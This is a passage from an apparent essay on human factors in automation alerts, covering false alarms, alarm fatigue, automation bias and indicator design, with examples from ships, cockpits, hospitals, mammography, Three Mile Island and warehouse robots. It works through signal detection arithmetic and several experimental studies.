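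Comparing the GPS position with Loran-C could have exposed the error at any time. The second officer did not routinely compare the two. The chief officer testified that he had done so at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. After the grounding, the master found that the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles and that Loran-C showed where the ship actually was. The chief officer's testimony is hard to reconcile with this, because the ship would have had to drift sideways at about three knots for the error to grow so much in four and a half hours.

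The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, their inadequate training in it, deficiencies in its design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The placement of the warning was also partly to blame. An officer who came to copy down the latitude and longitude saw figures that looked the same as always. If the receiver had withheld them until someone pressed a key to accept an estimated position, the next officer to plot a position would have had to deal with the lost signal first.

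### Cues that draw the eye

The one-second chirp was the only part of the receiver's warning that could have alerted an officer who was not already looking at the screen. An officer who missed it had to notice the abbreviations without a prompt.

To make mode changes more noticeable, Boeing's flight displays show a green box around a new mode label for ten seconds, on the principle that something that appears suddenly attracts the eye. Pilots still miss the box. Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004), in *Why Pilots Miss the Green Box*, traced this partly to the surroundings, because a new object stands out less among moving elements and similar colours. A flight display has plenty of both, and so does a warehouse full of flashing vehicles. A cue that works on a plain laboratory screen may therefore fail in real use.

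People can't read small text at the edge of the visual field, but they readily detect change and movement there. *Peripheral Visual Feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) compared the standard labels, in a simulator, with two displays that used peripheral vision to signal the automation's uncommanded mode changes. Pilots detected more of the changes and responded to them faster with either new display. Neither display interfered with the pilots' other visual tasks more than the standard labels did. *Good Vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) found similar gains from signalling the changes through touch, with or without a visual cue.

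Cues of this kind should help most with changes that a pilot would otherwise never look at, which made up 40% of changes in the study by Björklund and colleagues. But they carry very little information. A pilot who feels a vibration knows that something has changed, but still has to read the label and understand it.

Cues that announce mode changes also interrupt the pilot. The 418 mode changes in twelve one-hour flights come to about 35 an hour, so a cue for every change would go off roughly every 100 seconds. The pilots made 247 of those changes themselves. A cue for only the other 171 would go off about 14 times an hour, often for changes the pilot was expecting. People tend to stop responding to a signal that seldom matters.

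Another way to reduce interruptions is to alert people only to what they seem to have missed. In *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting*, researchers estimated pilots' awareness from their eye movements and used the estimate to trigger alerts. Ten certified pilots flew one trial with this system and one without it. A robot's supervisor could have a similar system, with a screen that drew attention to a fault only if she had not looked at it within, say, 20 seconds. The weakness of this approach is that the estimate can be wrong. A system that treated a look as proof of awareness would not have alerted the nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode and left it on.

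## How false alarms and unchanging signals lose their effect

A vibration or a flashing box can draw attention to an indicator, but people keep responding only while it seems worthwhile. When a packing worker walks over to a robot after an alert, she finds out whether the robot really was stuck. Within a few weeks she has formed an opinion of how reliable the alert is, which affects whether she gets up at all, and how quickly.

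### Why most alerts can be false

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s to study decisions under uncertainty, sorts an alert's behavior into four outcomes. When a robot is stuck, an alert that sounds is a hit and one that stays silent is a miss. When the robot is working normally, an alert that sounds is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

The software might check whether the robot is stuck by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far it has moved. But a healthy robot's wheels can also slip on a wet floor, so no cut-off perfectly separates stuck robots from healthy ones. The designer has to choose a decision threshold, the amount of slipping that sets off the alert. A lower threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms.

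How far the worker should believe an alert also depends on how common faults are. Let *p* be the probability of a fault in a given interval, *h* the share of faults that set off the alert, and *f* the share of fault-free intervals that set it off. True alerts then occur in a share *ph* of all intervals and false ones in a share (1 − *p*)*f*, so the share of alerts that are true is

*ph*/(*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

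When faults are rare, even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. If a fault occurs in 1 of 1,000 intervals, and the detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of fault-free intervals, then a million intervals produce 990 true alerts and 9,990 false ones. Only about 9% of the alerts are true. If each interval is a minute, the worker hears about 11 alerts in two eight-hour shifts, and about one of them is real. Silence is much more reliable, because only ten of the 989,020 silent intervals contain a fault, though this holds only for the kinds of fault that the detector can sense.

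The designer could raise the threshold. On the theory's usual assumption, that the measurements follow bell curves of equal width with and without a fault, the same detector could work at any of these settings:

| False alarm rate | Faults caught | Alerts per 1,000 intervals | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 11.0 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 1.9 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 0.9 | 89% |

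Removing 99 of every 100 false alarms makes the alert believable, but the detector then misses 18 faults in 100 instead of one. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a robot that might block a packing lane, but probably isn't for one that might block a fire door.

### What a steady green lamp is worth

People respond less to an indicator when its false alarms repeatedly make them check for problems that aren't there. A lamp that is nearly always green doesn't cause these needless checks, but it gives people little reason to look at it.

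Information theory measures how little. An observation that had probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If a lamp is green in 99.9% of glances, seeing green carries about 0.0014 bits and seeing any other colour carries about 10. The average is

0.999 × 0.0014 + 0.001 × 9.97 ≈ 0.011 bits per glance.

If a status lamp is green on all but one of a thousand glances, those glances together provide about as much information as eleven coin tosses. Most of that information comes from the one glance when the lamp is not green.

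Bits measure only how surprising a signal is. Whether a glance is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a missed change would do. But however serious that harm, 999 of every 1,000 skipped glances have no consequences, so ignoring the lamp seems safe until the operator misses a change that matters.

### Responding to alarms that are often wrong

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named the best-known effect of false alarms, the cry-wolf effect, in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, people who had waited for an electric shock that never came showed less fear at the next warning. Later researchers studied what people do in response to an alarm, which matters more in a warehouse than what they feel.

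*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use fallible alarms, reviews much of this work. One common pattern is probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Bliss and colleagues (1995) observed it with alarms of differing reliability. Just under 10% of their participants responded more extremely, ignoring an alarm system that was right 25% of the time or always answering one that was right 75% of the time.

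If every correct decision counts equally, the minority who responded in an extreme way did better. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers three-quarters of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

In a warehouse, some correct decisions usually matter more than others. Suppose answering an alert takes the worker a minute's walk, and leaving a true alert unanswered wastes 60 minutes of other people's time. Answering alerts then saves time overall if more than one in 60 is true. With the detector above, where 9% of alerts are true, each one-minute walk saves others more than five minutes on average, so she should answer every alert. If an unanswered true alert wasted only five minutes, she would save time overall by ignoring every alert. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't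 show by itself whether ignoring an alarm is reasonable or a lapse.

People tend to ignore fewer alarms when they can check whether the alarms are true. In four experiments that Schuler describes, Manzey and colleagues (2014) had participants run a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants who had no way to check often ignored the less reliable alarms. When participants could check the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But they went back to ignoring alarms when the second task became harder.

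Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people worked with an imperfect alarm while doing another task. The rate at which people acted on alarms without checking rose by about seven points for every ten-point rise in the share of alarms that were true. People checked more often as that share fell. They tended to check when fewer than about 70% of alarms were true and to act without checking when more were. Only three of the articles reported how often people checked alarms, so the 70% figure is a rough estimate.

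The kind of false alarm also matters. *Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes experiments by Madhavan and colleagues in which people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes they could easily see. That evidence suggests people would lose trust faster in a robot that reports an obstacle in a plainly empty aisle than in one that stops for a loose sheet of plastic. Chavaillaz and colleagues also tested whether it helps to explain an aid's mistakes. They had 120 students search X-ray images of baggage and gave some of them a written explanation of why the detection system sometimes failed. Those students took longer to decide and were no better at finding weapons.

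### Whether false alarms also spoil silence

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make alerts less believable but leave silence as trustworthy as before. Misses should reduce only reliance, because they make silence less trustworthy.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students in four groups. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range on half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials. One aid's 32 errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

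Students with the false-alarm aid took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for those with the perfect aid. Students with no aid responded to the same failures in 0.9 seconds, faster than those with the false-alarm aid. Students whose aid missed failures still responded to its alarms in 0.4 seconds, so the misses did not affect compliance, as predicted.

The false alarms had a wider effect than predicted. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet even before an alarm, they steered worse than the group with the perfect aid, apparently because they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. They suggested that false alarms lower people's opinion of the whole aid because they are more noticeable than misses and often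 annoying.

The experiment's results have another possible explanation. The false-alarm aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so when a trial began in silence, the alarm would probably still sound. A student who expected to have to check the gauge within seconds had good reason to read it in advance. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because the same students took longer to decide once the alarm sounded. But someone who distrusts an alarm may both prepare for it and double-check afterwards.

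Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how far the effects overlap. An earlier one by Dixon and Wickens, in which pilots flew a simulated drone, found the two responses relatively independent. Schuler lists a later study, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, among those in which false alarms harmed both responses.

It is also uncertain whether false alarms or misses are worse. In Wickens and Colcombe (2007), as summarized by Schuler, student pilots used aids that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. They did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made the two errors equally often. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that reducing the share of true alarms from 90% to 70% lowered unchecked compliance by about 25%, and that a smaller reduction in the share of correct silences, from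 98% to 93%, lowered unchecked reliance by about as much. They took this to mean that people are more sensitive to misses. But the share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%, while the share of wrong silences rose by a factor of 3.5, from 2% to 7%. If people respond to the proportional increase in errors, they may be about equally sensitive to both kinds.

### The 70% threshold

People still quote Wickens and Dixon's (2007) estimate of how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. They gathered 35 results from experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people doing the same task alone. The more often the aid was right, the more it helped. When it was right less than about 70% of the time, people did worse with it than without it. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation between results, so more than half had other causes.

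Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a more rigorous method and 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%, which doesn't rule out a benefit from an aid that is right only half the time. They also looked for a similar threshold in the share of alerts that were true, but found no statistically reliable relationship.

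A later experiment is consistent with a threshold in that region. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved their performance. But people gave those two aids much less weight than their accuracy justified, so a threshold based on how much an aid improves performance partly reflects how badly people use it.

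A more basic objection is that "percent correct" means little when faults are rare. The robot's detector in the earlier example is right in 99% of intervals, far above any version of the threshold, yet 91% of its alerts are false. A detector that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by making faults common, as Dixon and colleagues did with a fault on every second trial. At that rate, 99% of the alerts from the robot's detector would be true.

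Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a real system. Air traffic controllers use software called Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. The same software's accuracy was above the top of the researchers' confidence interval when they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no alert, and below the bottom when they counted none of those pairs. The manager of a warehouse robot would learn more from the number of alerts per shift, and how many of them are true, than from an accuracy figure.

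### How people learn an indicator's reliability

Nobody tells the packing worker that 9% of alerts are true. She has to learn it from what she finds when she answers them. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the delta rule, in which each experience moves a person's estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (outcome − old estimate).

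The outcome is 1 for a true alert and 0 for a false one, and *a* is the learning rate. If the worker initially believes that 90% of alerts are true and *a* is 0.1, ten false alarms in a row lower her estimate to 31%. A true alert then raises it only to 38%.

A learner of this kind gives recent events more weight than old ones, which is useful if the machine may change. Some versions of the rule have two learning rates, a slow one for ordinary periods and a fast one for when events differ sharply from what the learner expected. The version that fits best varies a good deal from person to person, and some people hardly seem to update at all.

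Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) studied how people adjust to changes in the reliability of an aid that helps them classify ships and submarines. In Schuler's account, people slowly used the aid more when it began badly and improved, and cut back by a larger amount when it began well and deteriorated. In a second study, participants underused the aid at first and were slow to adjust. These participants learned after each decision whether the aid had been right. A worker who has stopped answering alerts gets no such feedback, so she may still think the detector is unreliable after an engineer has fixed it.

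A decline in an automated aid's reliability is hard to spot, even for people looking for it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Afterwards, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked its individual verdicts and pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

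The researchers estimated the drop needed for half the participants to have pressed the button. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. After only 20 trials, it was more than 15 points for both, but this is an extrapolation because the largest drop in the experiment was 10 points.

A low threshold can come from readiness to press the button as well as from sensitivity to decline, so a higher threshold with a better aid doesn't necessarily mean that a good record makes people worse at noticing decline. Based on the coefficients that Tan and colleagues report, a typical participant working with the 75% aid had about a 31% chance of reporting a failure within 100 trials even if nothing had changed, compared with about 9% for the 90% aid. People with the better aid missed more small declines but also raised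 fewer false alarms of their own.

### Why people stop answering

Some of the clearest measurements of what staff call alarm fatigue come from hospitals. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video to time nurses' responses to patient monitors, observing 36 nurses for 210 hours and recording 5,070 alarms. No action was needed for 87% of clinical alarms in the intensive care unit and 99% on the ward. Some of these alarms were accurate, since a monitor can correctly report a brief dip in a child's oxygen level that needs no treatment. The more alarms needing no action a patient's monitor had given in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one.

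The term "alarm fatigue" names this pattern but doesn't explain it. The pattern could have at least three causes, and they call for different remedies.

Sensory habituation is a weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus, whatever the stimulus means. A nurse who has heard the same tone two hundred times may barely notice it. True alarms should dull the response as much as false ones do, and a new tone should restore it for a while. If a hospital removed most of its false alarms, the tone would become rare and responses should recover.

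Learned low value is a belief about the alarm. The nurse hears the tone but expects to find nothing wrong. A new tone should make little difference if she knows it comes from the same monitor. Removing false alarms should help, but only after she has answered enough of the remaining alarms to change her mind, or after someone she trusts has told her about the change. Removing true and false alarms in equal proportion should not help, because the same share of alarms would still be false.

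An overloaded nurse hears the alarm and thinks it may be real, but is busy with something else. Removing false alarms should help immediately, to the extent that it frees her time. Adding another nurse to the ward should also help, even if the alarms stay the same. If other work fills the time she gains, the benefit should disappear.

Adding robots can overload a worker even if the share of true alerts stays the same. The robot in the earlier example produces 11 alerts in 1,000 minutes. If each takes two minutes to check, one robot takes up about 2% of a worker's time and twenty take up 44%. Fifty would need about 1,100 minutes of checking in every 1,000.

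The hospital data fit all three explanations. Bonafide and colleagues wrote that alarm fatigue could account for their findings and that researchers still had to examine workload. Since the study counted earlier alarms from the same patient, the nurses may also have reasonably learned that a particular child's monitor tended to go off needlessly.

The chemical plant experiments distinguish between the explanations somewhat better. Giving people a way to check the alarms sharply reduced the number they ignored, even though the alarms were no more reliable. Habituation can't easily explain that, because a person has to notice an alarm before deciding to check it. People went back to ignoring alarms when their workload increased, which suggests overload. Habituation may matter more over months on a hospital ward than in a laboratory session, but neither study tested for it directly.

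### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm gives the same warning for a borderline reading as for an unmistakable one. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, sounds or looks different depending on how probable a fault is, so people can save their quickest response for the strongest warnings. It is mainly meant for situations where people have learned that an alarm is of little use, or where they get more alarms than they can handle.

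Sorkin and colleagues (1988), whose work Schuler reviews, compared a four-level alarm with an ordinary one. People steered with a joystick while monitoring a set of numbers. The graded alarm helped only when the steering was difficult, which suggests that its main use is deciding what to leave for later. Only six people took part, though each completed roughly 8,000 trials. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) tested a visual likelihood alarm in a simulated radar task. It changed where people looked and how ready they were to report a target, but not how well they told targets from other objects.

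Grading an alarm also puts most of the false alarms in the weaker grade. Suppose the robot gives a red alert for signals that pass the strictest setting in the earlier table, and an amber one for weaker signals that still pass the loosest. Over a million intervals, red catches 825 of the 1,000 faults with about 100 false alarms, so 89% of red alerts are true. Amber catches another 165 faults with about 9,890 false alarms, so only one amber alert in 61 is true. Workers will learn to trust red, but also that amber is almost never real. If they ignore amber altogether, they miss about a sixth of the faults. If checking an alert takes a minute's walk and missing a fault loses an hour, as assumed earlier, answering amber alerts takes about as much time as it saves. If the fault can wait, a silent amber light that workers check when they next pass would be better than a sound.

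Designers could tell people how reliable each alert level is instead of leaving them to learn it, but the choice of number matters. In another study that Schuler reviews, Bagheri and Jamieson told people what share of failures their aid would detect, and performance did not improve. Wang and colleagues (2009) told users of a system for identifying combat targets what share of its alerts were true, and these users relied on it more appropriately than those who had not been told. A person who sees an alert needs to know how likely it is to be true, which is the second number, and people are poor at working that out from the first. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians the accuracy of medical tests as probabilities, the physicians correctly worked out the chance that a patient with a positive result was ill in 10% of cases. When the same information was given as counts of patients,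 they did so in 46%. Labelling an amber light "about 1 in 60 of these is a real fault" would spare the worker the calculation.

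## When an all-clear signal replaces checking

A worker who ignores amber alerts has stopped trusting her robot's indicator. She can also trust it too much and leave the camera view closed whenever the lamp is green. Relying on the lamp usually saves her effort, but she won't catch faults that the indicator misses.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka measured both the benefit and the harm of an automated aid. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick, pressed a button as it passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had the aid, which told them when to respond. It failed to announce six of the 100 events across eight short flights. Skitka had told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

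Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups had the same gauges and map. A gauge that entered its red zone returned to a safe reading after ten seconds, so a student who waited for an alert from the aid missed the event.

The aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without the aid. They lost about two events because the aid was silent and about four because it gave wrong instructions, but they gained about eleven from its correct announcements. If silence had been its only fault and the students had behaved the same way, the aid could have missed about a quarter of all events before the losses cancelled the gains. That calculation treats every event as equally important, but in a warehouse the faults an indicator misses may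 be more serious than those it catches, since they include faults the designers did not foresee.

The aid's users underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain the misses. They still relied on it for much of their monitoring. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44), although they answered the questionnaire after the flights and may partly have been describing what they had just done.

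In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Skitka told some that they could check the aid's instructions, others that they had to, and others about the errors people tend to make with such aids. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction. None of this significantly changed the number of unannounced events they missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. If two people each missed events at that rate independently, a pair would miss only about 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large should have been visible with 48 pairs, although the second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to solve. Hearing about the typical errors did reduce the number of wrong instructions that students followed, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. The "Verify" prompt had little chance of preventing omission errors, because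 it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, and students made these errors when it gave none.

Experienced operators are affected too. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments detected fewer engine faults with a cockpit alerting system than without one. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an airline check pilot with 36 years' experience in jets who complained that most colleagues did not check the automation against raw data. This is one person's impression, but it concerns routine flying rather than a simulator.

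### Mammograms without a prompt

In breast screening, film readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. A computer-aided detection tool can mark areas for them to look at again. The tool used in one British trial had caught about 90% of cancers in an earlier evaluation, but it also placed an average of about two marks per case. Most marks were therefore false alarms, and a case with no marks looked reassuring.

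For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues chose 60 cases, half of them cancers, on which the tool had done unusually badly. It had marked ten of the 30 cancers correctly, marked the wrong places on eleven and marked nothing on nine. Twenty readers who knew the tool from the earlier trial saw the cases with its marks, and 19 other readers saw them without. The percentages are the shares of correct decisions.

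| Type of case | With the tool's marks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The drop from 46% to 21% is based on only nine cancers. Experienced readers later re-examined the films, knowing where the cancers were, and the researchers concluded from their judgements that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable. Four of these six were among the nine unmarked cancers. If those four are excluded, readers caught 33% of unmarked cancers with the tool and 54% without it.

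The researchers planned the comparison group only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers at random. The group with the tool included twelve radiologists and the unaided group six, so higher qualifications are unlikely to explain why the unaided readers did better. But the unaided readers also did better on cancers the tool had marked correctly, where the marks should have helped the other group. Although that difference was not statistically significant, it suggests that some difference between the groups may also have contributed to the gap on unmarked cancers.

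Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly. They may also have seen something doubtful and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, although its makers had not designed it to help with that judgement. The normal cases help separate these explanations. Readers wrongly recalled 6% of unmarked normal cases with the tool and 12% without it, so they were demanding stronger evidence for recall when they used the tool. Under the bell-curve assumption usual in signal detection theory, that stricter standard alone would have lowered detection of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%. Without the four doubtful cancers, it would have lowered detection from 54% to about 39%, but the actual figure was 33%. In both calculations, the stricter standard explains more than half of the loss, and less careful searching could explain the rest.

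The readers had some reason to find a missing mark reassuring. In the sets they had seen during the trial, between 8% and 25% of unmarked cases were cancers, compared with a third of all cases. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody told the readers about the change, and many did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

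Alberdi and colleagues caution that people may behave differently in a test with so many cancers than in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Still, the five satisfied readers point to a problem with judging an indicator by asking its users. When a detector starts to miss things, users may notice only that it gives fewer alerts, and they may welcome the change.

### When two aids fail together

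A site might add another indicator to try to solve the problem. A 2025 experiment from Western Australia tested something close to this with 192 people in a simulated air traffic control task. Some had an aid that highlighted aircraft in conflict or likely to pass close to each other, but had to resolve the conflicts themselves. Others had an aid that resolved conflicts automatically, and some had both. The automation failed once.

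When the resolving aid failed, people who also had working highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolving aid, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But when the highlighting failed at the same time, their miss rate was 15 points higher than if they had never had it. When people had only the highlighting and it failed, their miss rate was 42 points higher than that of people who had only the resolving aid. The 42-point figure compares two different kinds of failure, so the 15-point figure is a better measure of the harm from the highlighting. The researchers concluded that people relied too much on the highlights to direct their attention.

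If these differences held elsewhere, the highlighting would reduce misses only if it worked during at least about two-thirds of the resolving aid's failures. Whether it does depends on what makes the two aids fail. If both use the same position data, one bad reading can make both fail. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had several displays that matched because they all used the same receiver. A warehouse would repeat that arrangement by adding a second lamp driven by the robot's own position estimate.

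### What people check, and what failures teach them

People can use raw data to correct a wrong indicator only if they look at the data and understand it. A research group in Berlin recorded whether people looked, using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something went wrong, an automated aid sounded an alarm and named the fault. The readings that could confirm or contradict the aid's diagnosis stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, and then remained visible for ten seconds, so the computer could record every look.

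Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this task and told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults that occurred during training. In the main session, the aid announced the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% did not notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The students who had experienced missed faults had also checked more while everything seemed normal, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

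The next time the aid missed a fault, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. Experiencing the aid's first miss had apparently improved the first group's detection, which the warning had not done. This is an example of the first-failure effect, in which people are worse at detecting the first failure they encounter than later ones. The groups were small, but the difference between them at the first miss was large.

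The students who had learned not to trust the aid's silence did not become more careful about its diagnoses. When it named the wrong fault, 74% of all the students carried out the repair it suggested, with about equal numbers from each group. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often while the aid was quiet. A trainer who wants operators to check both the diagnoses and the readings would therefore have to show them both wrong diagnoses and faults that the aid misses.

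A larger experiment also found that experiencing a wrong diagnosis helped. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students work with a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. In the longer sessions, students who had seen that error opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. At the end of the session, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right five or twenty times in a row made no significant difference.

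Five of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of these five seem to have had little or no awareness of what they saw, and the other apparently discounted it. A log of when the packing worker opens her camera view can likewise overstate how much she checks. The site could occasionally ask her to enter something that only the camera shows, such as the shelf number beside the robot.

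It is less clear whether people check more when an aid leaves more of the work to them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended actions and one that carried them out after the operator agreed. Operators showed about the same complacency and automation bias with all three. But in an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on aircraft icing, which Manzey and colleagues describe, the type of aid did matter. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and their performance dropped more when the aid recommended a response than when it only showed where the ice was. A display that only shows a condition may be somewhat safer than one that recommends an action, but people can accept either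 without checking.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

People sometimes rely on an indicator wrongly because it doesn't show what they think it shows. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, opened when the pressure rose, as it was supposed to. It then failed to close when the pressure fell, and the reactor lost coolant through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a light in the control room had shown only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

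The plant had installed the light because the valve had stuck open about a year earlier, but the light could not show whether the valve had stuck open again. The President's Commission concluded that the light contributed to the confusion during the accident, along with deficiencies in the operators' training.

An indicator that shows what a machine was commanded to do is correct whenever the machine carries out the command. Operators who check it against the machine during normal running will find it right every time and trust it more, but it will always be wrong when the valve sticks. An indicator of a sensed state takes its signal from the machine, for example from a switch that the valve presses as it closes. The switch can stick too, so a designer might also measure the flow in the pipe beyond the valve, which is what the operators ultimately care about.

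Designers of robot displays face the same choice. A "stopped" lamp could light when the software sends the stop command, when sensors show that the wheels have stopped turning, or when the robot's position stops changing. On a wet floor the wheels may lock while the robot keeps sliding, and only the lamp based on position would stay off. If the designer can show only that the command was sent, the worker can at least learn from a label reading "stop command sent" that the robot may still be moving.

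### How much less to look

A good indicator does give a supervisor reason to check the raw data less often. In the earlier example of a robot that fails once in 100 hours, the best interval between looks was √(2*k*/(*rc*)), or about 14 minutes. Suppose that an indicator now announces a share *d* of failures. Assume that the supervisor notices every announced failure at once, and leave false alarms out of the calculation. Her looks then matter only for the remaining share, 1 − *d*, so the failure rate *r* in the formula shrinks to *r*(1 − *d*) and the best interval becomes

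*T* = √(2*k*/(*rc*(1 − *d*))).

If the indicator signals 90% of failures, the interval between her checks grows from about 14 minutes to about 45. A failure it does not signal then lasts about 22 minutes on average before she finds it. But only one failure in ten goes unsignaled, so the average delay over all failures falls from about 7 minutes to 2.2.

Now suppose she believes the indicator announces 99% of failures, when it announces 90%, so she looks every 141 minutes. Unannounced failures last about 71 minutes on average, and the average over all failures is back to about 7 minutes, the same as with no indicator.

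The supervisor decides how often to check based on the share of failures she believes the indicator misses. If her estimate is the square of the true share, the average delay before she finds a failure is the same as it would be without an indicator. For example, an indicator that misses one failure in ten doesn't reduce the average delay if she thinks it misses one in a hundred. If she thinks it misses even fewer, failures last longer on average than they did before the site installed it.

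Averages also don't show how long the longest delays are. Suppose a robot blocking a fire door becomes seriously dangerous after 30 minutes. The table shows how many failures would last longer than that if she checked at perfectly regular intervals.

| Situation | Minutes between looks | Average delay, all failures | Average delay, unannounced failures | Failures lasting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
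| No indicator | 14 | 7.1 min | 7.1 min | None |
| Announces 90%, and she knows it | 45 | 2.2 min | 22 min | 3.3% |
| Announces 90%, but she believes 99% | 141 | 7.1 min | 71 min | 7.9% |
| Announces 90%, and she keeps the old interval | 14 | 0.7 min | 7.1 min | None |

Even a supervisor who judges the indicator correctly will leave one failure in thirty unattended for more than half an hour, which never happened before. The 45-minute interval is best only if each extra minute of delay does the same amount of harm, which isn't true of a blocked fire door. The site could instead keep the old interval. The combined burden of looks and delays would then be about 74% greater than at 45 minutes, but still only a little over half of what it was without the indicator.

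The supervisor is unlikely to discover her mistake from experience. If a robot fails once every 100 hours and its indicator detects 90% of failures, she will encounter an undetected failure about once every 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour working days. The Berlin experiments suggest that encountering such a failure would change how often she checks, and that a warning alone would have much less effect, so there is a good case for staging an undetected failure during her training.

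## Displays that show confidence and operating limits

A supervisor can learn from a staged failure that her indicator sometimes misses faults, but not when the next fault is likely. If a robot fails far more often on the wet floor by the loading dock than in a dry aisle, any fixed checking interval will be too long for the wet floor or too short for the aisle. A display whose reading changed with the risk could help her time her checks better.

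Researchers have tried two versions of this idea. A confidence display shows the machine's current confidence reading. A limit display shows how close the machine is to the edge of what it can handle, such as the hardest braking it can do. Both can change during normal running, unlike a steady green lamp. The lamp in the earlier example gave about a hundredth of a bit of information per glance. A gauge that often changes between glances gives far more, so a supervisor has better reason to keep looking at it.

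### Pilots flying in ice

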